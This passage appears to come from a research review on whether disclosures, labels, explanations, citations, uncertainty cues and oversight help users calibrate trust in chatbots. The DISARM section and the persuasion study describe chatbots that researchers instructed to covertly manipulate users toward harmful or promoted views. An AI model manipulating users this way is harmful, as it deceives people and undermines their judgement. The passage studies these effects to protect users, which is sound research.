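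Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had been told that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so a vague indication of purpose was not enough to produce the resistance that the full instructions did. It is unclear which part of the instructions mattered most, but the order to conceal the aim may explain much of the resistance, since people tend to dislike learning that someone wanted to hide something from them. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would probably remove that order, and might then lose less of its influence.

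Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest modelling disclosure on the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisers to label political advertisements and name their sponsors. But a company could describe its purpose misleadingly, so the researchers want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The effect of disclosures might also fade as people got used to them. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so their figures do not apply to political conversations in general.

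### Is less persuasion better calibration?

Changing one's mind by 12.6 points can be reasonable. If the chatbot gave good evidence, some participants had reason to support the policy more, and the intent disclosure may have made them change their minds less than the evidence justified. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this drawback, and mention that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people about serious problems.

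Calibration requires people to respond differently to good and bad advice. The made-up figures below show two ways a notice could make users more cautious. Without the notice, users accept 80% of a chatbot's good answers and 40% of its bad ones.

| | No notice | Notice makes users warier of everything | Notice helps users spot bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 80% | 63% | 80% |
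| Bad answers accepted | 40% | 23% | 20% |
| Right decisions if half the answers are good | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Right decisions if 90% of the answers are good | 78% | 64% | 80% |

Both notices reduce over-reliance by about half. But in signal detection terms, general wariness changes only users' bias (how readily they accept any answer), while spotting bad answers improves their sensitivity (how well they tell good answers from bad). Wariness leaves the number of right decisions unchanged when half the answers are good, but substantially reduces it when most are good, because users then reject far more good answers than bad ones.

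The UK experiment cannot show whether its intent disclosure makes people better judges of a chatbot's arguments or just more resistant to them, because all the participants used the same persuasive chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to give some people a chatbot with sound arguments and others one with misleading arguments, and show the disclosure to half of each group. If the disclosure made both chatbots less persuasive by the same amount, it would have increased people's resistance without improving their judgement.

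### Exposing manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a much more detailed disclosure, a chat interface called DISARM that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. After the third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply names the kind of pressure involved (emotional, cognitive or social). A user who clicks on the reply sees the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counts the tactics used so far.

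The design came from interviews with 12 people who tried a prototype. They liked the tags but rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat, which some found overwhelming. They also tended not to want repeated warnings, which supports the European Commission's concern about banner blindness.

In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to secretly steer each of them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions for someone who wanted help managing money. About half the participants used DISARM, and the others used an ordinary chat window.

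On a 100-point scale, people with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Confidence in their own beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

DISARM also changed what people thought of the chatbot. Their average agreement that it had good intentions was 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 in the other group. Smith and colleagues report such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings:

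| Rating | Effect of DISARM (d) |
|---|---|
| Ethical | −0.85 |
| Had good intentions | −0.84 |
| Reliable | −0.78 |
| Capable | −0.52 |
| User plans to act on the advice | −0.52 |
| Advice is biased | +0.67 |

If the ratings follow a normal curve, a d of −0.84 means that the average DISARM user thought worse of the chatbot's intentions than about 80% of the other group did. The average DISARM user also had weaker plans to act on the advice than about 70% of the other group. People's opinion of the chatbot's intentions fell further than their willingness to follow its advice.

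This resembles the gap between trust and reliance in research on automation, but there may be a simpler explanation. Smith and colleagues asked participants whether they planned to act on "at least some" of the advice. Someone who decided that the chatbot was dishonest could still sensibly plan to follow a harmless suggestion about budgeting. The researchers also did not test whether the difference between the two effects was statistically significant, and they measured intentions, not behaviour.

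Some people may also follow advice they distrust. Smith and colleagues cite research on human advisers in which disclosing a conflict of interest made clients trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Disclosure can therefore lower trust without protecting the person who reads it. In the DISARM experiment, however, disclosure did protect people's beliefs, at least until the end of the session.

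The DISARM users showed little open resistance. They went along with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages, argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4%, and questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. But participants sent about eight messages per conversation, and these figures include the roughly three they sent before the warning appeared. They may have been much less compliant afterwards.

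This experiment comes closer than the UK one to measuring better judgement, because the chatbot's aim was harmful and moving away from it was usually right. But every participant used a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether people using DISARM would have kept trusting good advice from an honest one. The existing data may partly answer this. The chatbot did not have to use a tactic in every reply, so the researchers could check whether people resisted the tagged replies more than the untagged ones.

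There is some sign that distrust spread to other AI assistants, whether or not they deserved it. After the researchers told both groups about the chatbot's hidden aim at the end of the study, both trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among the people who had used DISARM (d = −0.32).

DISARM also had access to the manipulative chatbot's plan for each reply, which revealed the tactic in advance. No real product would have that access. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately about which replies contained them, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance. An interface that relied on such labels would put warnings on honest replies and miss manipulative ones, which could leave users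 worse at telling them apart than having no warnings.

### When the news that it is AI lowers trust

The label in the UK experiment had little effect on people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019), an older field experiment, tested disclosure on people who did not already know. More than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a voice chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not reveal what it was, it sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

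Customers who knew that the caller was a machine were more abrupt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same chatbot could match skilled workers when customers did not know. Disclosure lowered their opinion of its competence without affecting how competent it was. Trust, as measured by behaviour, fell generally, but customers' judgement did not improve. Some customers may still have been better off, since an unexpected sales call warrants caution.

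The difference from the UK result may also arise because customers can end a sales call as soon as they hear the word "AI", whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete at least two rounds. The researchers therefore could not measure whether a notice stops people from engaging at all, which may be one of a notice's main effects in ordinary life. The sales calls also took place years before most people had talked to a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the same announcement might put off fewer customers now.

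In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on imagined disputes, people trusted the same neutral replies less when they believed an AI had written them. But Boissin and colleagues found that people's beliefs about who was speaking made little difference to how far they were persuaded. A notice could therefore lower people's reported trust in a chatbot without much changing its influence on them.

People can also lose trust in someone who admits to using AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on people and organisations, including professors, managers, analysts and investment funds. Those who disclosed using AI for their work consistently earned less trust than those who did not. Schilke and Reimann attribute this mainly to legitimacy, because observers felt that using AI was not a proper way to do the work. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present,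 among people who thought AI was accurate. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory removed the loss.

These experiments concern trust in the person who uses the tool, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. They do show a problem for any disclosure rule, because if an honest company loses trust by disclosing its use of AI and a dishonest one keeps it by staying silent, users end up trusting the dishonest one more. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. Enforcement could therefore make disclosure the better choice for companies that expect to be found out.

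### Certification labels

An AI notice shows people what kind of system they are using. A certification label is supposed to show that someone has checked the system, which is much more relevant to how far people should trust it.

Two studies differ on whether certification labels raise trust. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302. A label increased both stated trust and willingness to use AI in the low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios they described, and people wanted a label more when the stakes were high. Wischnewski and colleagues (2024), in *In Seal We Trust?*, found that a seal generally made no difference to trust in an AI system. It was associated with higher trust only among participants who trusted the institution that issued it.

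The results are compatible if the people in the Swiss-led survey by Scharowski and colleagues were mostly willing to believe whoever backed the label. Laux and colleagues ask whether trust in institutions produces acceptance of a technology or the reverse. Wischnewski and colleagues' finding fits the first view, although people who trust institutions may simply be more trusting in general. Either way, a label would have the least effect on people who distrust the authorities.

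The interviews in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* suggest that a label can ease people's worries about privacy and data handling, but is less able to settle doubts about how well the system performs. Performance usually matters more to a chatbot user deciding whether to believe an answer.

How much a label should raise trust depends on how strict the assessment is. Suppose 70% of the medical chatbots on the market are good enough for their purpose. A strict assessor certifies 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so about 92% of certified chatbots are good, compared with 13% of uncertified ones. A lax assessor certifies 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, so only 71% of certified chatbots are good and the label gives users almost no information. If both assessors use the same label, users cannot know which one issued it, and their trust may rise by the same amount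 in both cases.

Both label studies measured stated trust, so neither shows whether labels improve calibration. A better experiment would give people several chatbots of known quality, certify some accurately and others wrongly, and record which ones people relied on. It could also tell a random half of the participants that the law requires an assessment, to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of the label. If people relied more on all the certified chatbots, even those that gave bad answers, the label would have replaced their judgement instead of improving it.

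Even an accurate label would apply to a whole product, so it could help a user choose a chatbot but not judge which of that chatbot's answers are good.

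## Do explanations, sources, stated uncertainty and human oversight prevent misplaced trust?

Information attached to each answer could help users in ways that a label on the whole product cannot. Such information is a form of transparency, which NIST says promotes understanding and so "increases confidence in the AI system".

Increasing people's confidence in a system helps only those who had too little. A lawyer who overestimates how often a chatbot's legal citations are correct should trust them less, and would gain most from knowing which ones were false. NIST accepts that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate. But in its section on explainability, it also assumes that people see risk in a system because they cannot make sense of its output, when sometimes they see risk because the output is wrong.

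Li and Aral (2025) tested something close to NIST's claim in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They asked 4,927 US adults to rate answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group also read Google's explanation of how its AI search works, which describes pros and cons and says that high-quality web results reduce errors. On average, the explanation did not change how much people trusted the answers, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, who probably had the least experience of its mistakes. The experiment measured only trust, not whether people could tell good answers from bad ones.

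### Explanations

Explanations should help because a reader who sees the reasons for an answer can check them for errors. But a chatbot's explanation is usually a set of supporting details, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed 16 people using ChatGPT. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, took its supporting details as a partly faithful account of its reasoning.

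Research on older AI systems had often found that explanations made people accept more advice, including wrong advice. Kim and colleagues tested whether this was also true of language models. They gave 308 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Only some of the answers came with an explanation.

An explanation raised agreement with Theta from 67.2% to 78.2% when its answer was right, and from 78.2% to 82.8% when it was wrong. People agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations also left people satisfied whether or not the answer was true. When the answer was wrong, 65.3% of people who saw no explanation wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who saw one.

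People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the 12 wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, meaning roughly half of South Americans live there.

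So readers can use an explanation to catch an error if the error is visible. Even then, they missed about seven in ten wrong answers. The contradictions also arose by chance in three questions, which may have been easier than the others. If newer models contradict themselves less often but still make factual mistakes, readers will have fewer of these clues.

### Sources and citations

A link lets users check the answer against a source that the chatbot did not write. This works only if the link leads to a real, relevant page and the user reads it. But people may take the link itself as a sign of quality.

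Li and Aral found that reference links raised trust, and that links to invalid or invented sources raised it as much as valid ones did. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot, which gave answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random web pages retrieved for other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

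The two experiments had conflicting results on whether people notice bad sources, possibly because Ding and colleagues' participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it. The address could reveal an irrelevant source, such as a page about houseplants cited in an answer about tax, but an invented link can look right until someone opens it.

Few people check the sources that a conversational AI cites. In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked the citations for only 9.77% of the answers that had any, and they trusted those answers less than the ones they didn't check. They may have checked answers they already doubted, or checking may have lowered their trust. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time. People opened sources far more often in the earlier study, where they had to think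 aloud for a researcher.

In questionnaires, people report using sources more often than they open them. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an experiment with medical questions, participants reported using the linked pages for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but logs recorded clicks for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

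Sources still improved people's judgement in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The conditions were favourable, because all the sources were real and most seemed accurate. Even so, people who opened a source for a wrong answer agreed with Theta 63% of the time. Some may have read too little of the page or found nothing on it that settled the question.

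Whether sources should come with an explanation depends on how accurate the chatbot is. The table shows the share of final answers that would be correct at two levels of accuracy. The second column of figures assumes that people would respond to the chatbot's right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| What accompanied the answer | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
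|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Showing sources without an explanation works best when a chatbot is unreliable, because it does the most to stop people accepting errors. If the chatbot's answers are mostly right, adding an explanation helps more than adding sources, because it persuades people to accept those answers.

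### Stated uncertainty

If a chatbot states when an answer is uncertain, users can check only the answers that need it. This requires the chatbot to express more uncertainty when it is wrong, and users to understand those statements.

Small differences in wording greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time if it began "I am certain it's". Even the near-synonyms "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm pretty certain it's" produced different rates, 52% and 80%.

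The most encouraging result comes from *I'm Not Sure, But…*, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search tool, which was wrong on four of the questions. For one group, some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another group, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

First-person hedging raised participants' overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The improvement came on questions the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from 33.0% to 47.8%. On those it got right, accuracy stayed at about 90%. Impersonal hedging helped less, and its effect on overall accuracy was not statistically significant. The researchers planned the overall comparison in advance, but the split between right and wrong AI answers was exploratory.

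Hedging may have worked by prompting people to search the web themselves. Participants in the first-person group reported doing so for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged answers. But this group was also less inclined to use the system, rating this 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedging. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that helped users most.

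Newer experiments are less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing people a language model's own uncertainty estimates helped them answer eight hard medical questions. The 192 participants, all US residents with degrees, could open links or search the web. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw individual words shaded red according to how unsure the model was of them. None of these displays improved participants' accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them.

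Shading the AI's words according to how likely the model was to choose them raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. A model can give high probability to the words of a false statement, so a false sentence with little red shading may look safe.

People who saw uncertainty scores for each step opened fewer links and searched the web less than people who saw no uncertainty information, perhaps because seeing the scores felt like checking the answer. The paper's figures for clicks and searches vary between analyses, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Villavicencio and colleagues also note that language models tend to be overconfident, which would limit the usefulness of any display based on the models' own estimates.

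Confidence labels can sway people even when they are unrelated to accuracy. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US users of generative AI one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Many answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, though both effects were small.

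This experiment shows that confidence labels influence people, but it does not show that accurate labels would fail. If a chatbot showed high confidence mainly when it was right, the same influence would improve users' judgement.

Users would still have to interpret the label. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to, even though the label was supposed to guide her checking.

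Li and Aral found that colour-coding passages by the AI's certainty lowered trust. Marking only the uncertain passages lowered trust more than marking both certain and uncertain ones. They conclude that showing the AI's certainty reduces trust whether that certainty is high or low, but they did not test a version that marked only the certain passages.

### General disclaimers

A disclaimer reminds people that a chatbot can be wrong or is no substitute for a professional. If it appears with every answer, it cannot show which answers are wrong. At best, it persuades people to check more or to ask someone better qualified.

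*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three measures on 400 people: a disclaimer, highlighted uncertainty, and a version that left the AI's answer implicit. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice. The measures reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept good advice. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

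Many models now rarely say that they are unqualified to give medical advice. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure is less reliable than the later ones because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions, at 2.5%, where a mistake could be serious.

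*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) found more disclaimers in answers about mental health. Of 35,055 answers from 41 models, including several released in 2026, 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one models included this disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. The rate showed no clear trend from older to newer models.

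Advice to see a professional was much more common, appearing in 85% of the answers. Sharma and colleagues did not count such advice as a disclaimer, so their figures do not show that models had stopped giving it. The models gave it in 95% of answers to people who wrote as patients or relatives and 66% of answers to people who wrote as clinicians. These percentages are approximate because a language model counted the answers, and it found such advice more often than human reviewers did. Both teams used the models through programming interfaces, so they did not see any warnings that a company's app displays around the chat.

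Unlike the disclaimer "I am not a doctor", advice to see a doctor gives patients something to do. But when nearly every answer includes it, they cannot use it to tell an urgent problem from a minor one.

### Human oversight and Article 14

All of these safeguards leave the final judgement to a person. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

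Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, does not cover most consumer chatbots because they are not high-risk by default. From December 2027, a hospital that uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first will need trained people to oversee it. A patient who asks a general chatbot about chest pain has to judge the answer alone, and the Act gives private users no oversight role or training.

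*I'm Not Sure, But…* shows automation bias clearly because it included a group who answered the medical questions without AI. On the questions that the AI got wrong, this group was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw the AI's unhedged answers. Both groups could search the web, but people without AI reported doing so for 92.9% of questions and people with it for only 19.1%. Many of the people with AI could presumably have found the right answer if they had searched.

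People who know that AI makes mistakes can still miss them. Many of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants said they checked answers because AI can be wrong, but participants who saw no uncertainty display still accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant, who reported checking carefully by web search and feeling very confident, got only half the questions right, no better than guessing.

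Training people about automation bias has had mixed results. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) studied people who worked with an automated aid, alone or in pairs. Training reduced errors from following the aid's wrong instructions, but not errors from missing problems the aid failed to report. Working in pairs did not prevent either kind of error. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the wider research and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

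These findings predate chatbots, but chatbot users can make both kinds of error. A nurse might accept a wrong dose, or fail to notice that an answer about a drug leaves out a dangerous interaction. The second error is harder to catch because nothing in the answer looks wrong. Teaching users what a good answer should contain might help more than a general lesson about bias.

Designers can also force people to stop and think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this on 199 people who used an AI decision aid. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't.

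Spending longer on a question does not guarantee a better answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants shown impersonal hedging spent about 23 seconds longer on questions where the AI expressed doubt than on the others, but their accuracy was almost the same (70.3% and 69.4%). The comparison is rough because the questions differed. Still, someone who knows little about medicine may not benefit from more time to think unless they also look something up. Gulati and Oliver suggest that chatbots should prompt reflection and offer alternatives. Alternatives would at least give the user something to compare.

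### Better judgement or just more or less trust?

The table compares the safeguards in three of the experiments by how many percentage points they changed agreement with the AI.

| Safeguard | Experiment | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Sources | Kim and colleagues | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| Explanation and sources | Kim and colleagues | +12.7 | −1.3 |
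| First-person hedging | *I’m Not Sure, But…* | +1.7 | −14.8 |
| Impersonal hedging | *I’m Not Sure, But…* | +0.2 | −7.1 |
| Shaded words | Villavicencio and colleagues | +5.9 | +5.6 |
| Score for each step | Villavicencio and colleagues | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score for the whole answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | −6.1 | +3.4 |

Sources and first-person hedging helped people most to tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because both can lead users to evidence outside the chatbot's answer. Shaded words raised agreement by almost the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so they only made people more trusting. Explanations also mainly made people more trusting. They raised agreement more when the AI was right, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. The score for the whole answer seems to have made judgement worse, but this may be chance.

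At best, general disclaimers make people more cautious overall. Enforced pauses and training can reduce over-reliance, but there is less evidence that they help people keep accepting good advice.

The AI in all three experiments was wrong half the time, much more often than today's best chatbots are on most questions. Frequent errors give people a reason to keep checking. Someone who checks the sources for 20 answers and finds every answer correct may well have stopped checking by the time the chatbot makes a mistake.

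## Why can a compliance test not stand in for a study of users?

A chatbot can comply with every rule that applies to it while its users misjudge its answers. A compliance test checks the system and its provider, so it does not measure trust, which is one person's attitude to the system for a particular task.

The AI Act has two assessment procedures for high-risk systems. In the internal procedure, described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. In the external procedure, described in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an outside body examines the quality management system and the documentation. A provider may include user tests in its documentation, but the assessment determines whether the system complies, not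 whether people trust it when they should.

The assessors do not measure trustworthiness itself either. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues point out that the word appears in the Act's binding provisions only in Article 1, on its purpose, and Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct. Engineers can measure narrower properties such as robustness and accuracy, but these can conflict. Making a system more robust may make it less accurate, so setting the targets involves deciding which matters more.

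The same product may differ from one user to the next. One person may have a free account that remembers nothing, and another a paid account with a year of stored conversations. Fabes and colleagues therefore treat the relationship between a user and a chatbot as the unit to study. An assessor can test the product but not every user's relationship with it.

An inspector can confirm from a screenshot that a chatbot displayed a notice, but would have to ask people whether they understood it. Learning whether the notice changed what people did would require comparing them with people who never saw it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made that comparison and found that their label did not make people harder to persuade.

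### Studies of old models

By the time a study of users appears, the model it tested is often out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications on language models in healthcare and measured the time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's own publication. The average gap grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The gap was 21 months for the median randomised trial and three months for the median preprint, a paper released before peer review.

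Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the length of trials. Of the randomised trials, 62% used a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions. Among studies of families still in development, trials used models no older than those in other studies, although this comparison included only 22 trials. But a slow trial can begin with a current model and end with a discontinued one, so trial length may still be part of the explanation.

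Faster peer review would not solve the problem of journal articles coming out after the successor to the model they cover. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) found that for 80.6% of such articles, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript.

Readers can also misunderstand what a study covers. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), about half of the abstracts of such evaluations draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested, and only 18.4% of full papers give the date of testing.

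Findings about people may last longer than findings about models. If patients leave out an important symptom, a newer model will not solve the problem just by knowing more medicine, though it might by asking better questions. A study's age matters more for figures that depend on both the person and the model, such as how many wrong answers people accept.

### Answers without an agreed standard

Over-reliance is hard to count when experts disagree about which answers people should have rejected. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by doctors on whether a chatbot's reply met a written criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Each case had only about two judgements, so a larger panel would probably have disagreed more often. If a user follows advice that two doctors disagree about, the doctors could also disagree about whether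 the user relied on it too much.

The best reply may also depend on something the user has not yet mentioned. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice to patients, includes a patient who describes their symptoms vaguely. They need emergency care if they go on to mention weakness on one side of the body, but brief self-care advice might be enough if they had only skipped a meal and soon felt better. A good first reply would be a question with a short safety warning, which the user can't accept or reject in the way most measures of reliance require.

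### High scores and poor results

Even where doctors agree on the right answer, a model's score may not predict how well people do when they use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

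Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly. The table compares these results with what the models told participants.

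| Model | Right course of action, full scenario | Named a relevant condition, full scenario | Named a relevant condition, talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants did much worse than the models. In all three groups, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

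Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's first message left out details the model needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. When a model named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the lists, so their answers were hardly better than the models' suggestions as a whole.

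Two tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. In the second test, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

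The trial does not test trust directly. Someone may leave out a correct suggestion because they doubt it or because they cannot tell it from the wrong ones. The scenarios were also invented, and the data are from 2024, so newer models might ask better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests should cover how well models question patients, since doctors learn so much this way. It cites an older study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

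The problem also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people work through exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot. On its own, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. People using GPT-4o scored only nine points higher than those using the weaker model, or five if they had first tried the question themselves. Users sometimes left out parts of the question, but they also caught some of the chatbot's mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes.

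Across individual questions, the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy correlated at about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been about 0.9 if users had done as well as the model. A model's score is therefore a weak guide to how well people will do with it.

### Comparing two chatbots

Suppose chatbot X is right 95% of the time and users accept 70% of its answers. Chatbot Y is right 75% of the time and users accept 90%. If acceptance is a fair measure of trust, people trust Y more even though X is more accurate. Trust in Y also looks better calibrated, because the gap between accuracy and acceptance is 15 points for Y and 25 for X, but Y's users accept too many answers and X's users accept too few.

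These averages do not show which answers people accepted. The table is based on the assumption that users cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and so accept both at the same rate.

| Out of 100 answers | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 28.5 | 7.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3.5 | 22.5 |
| Answers misjudged | 32 | 30 |

Users with better or worse judgement could produce the same averages. X's users could misjudge from 25 to 35 answers, and Y's from 15 to 35. Even an acceptance rate that exactly matched the chatbot's accuracy would prove little about users' judgement. If 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right and users accept 80, they may have judged every answer correctly, or they may have accepted all 20 wrong answers and rejected 20 right ones.

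Counting mistakes for each answer would solve that problem, but not the question of how much each kind of mistake matters. Let *k* be the harm of accepting a wrong answer, compared with a harm of 1 for rejecting a right one. The total harm per 100 answers is then

X: 28.5 + 3.5*k*

Y: 7.5 + 22.5*k*

The totals are equal when *k* is about 1.1. Someone who wants ideas for dinner may lose little by trying a bad recipe, so *k* is low and Y is the better choice. For a question about the dose of a medicine, *k* might be 50, and the harm would be about 204 for X and 1,133 for Y. Rejecting a right answer also does less harm if the user then looks it up elsewhere.

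Researchers cannot determine *k* by measurement. They could ask people how bad they consider each mistake, but someone would still have to decide whose view counts. A hospital with a crowded emergency department may worry about chatbots that send healthy people there, while a patient may worry more about a missed stroke. Bean and colleagues reported overestimates and underestimates of severity separately because their consequences differ. Readers can therefore apply their own weights, but a regulator who has to pass or fail a chatbot must choose a value for *k*.

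### Separate frameworks

In *Earned, Not Manufactured*, Gulati (2026) repeats Gulati and Oliver's call for separate frameworks for trust and trustworthiness, and wants research on behaviour to strengthen the official standards. Separate frameworks would at least stop companies from presenting a popular chatbot as trustworthy, and regulators from assuming that users will trust a compliant one appropriately.

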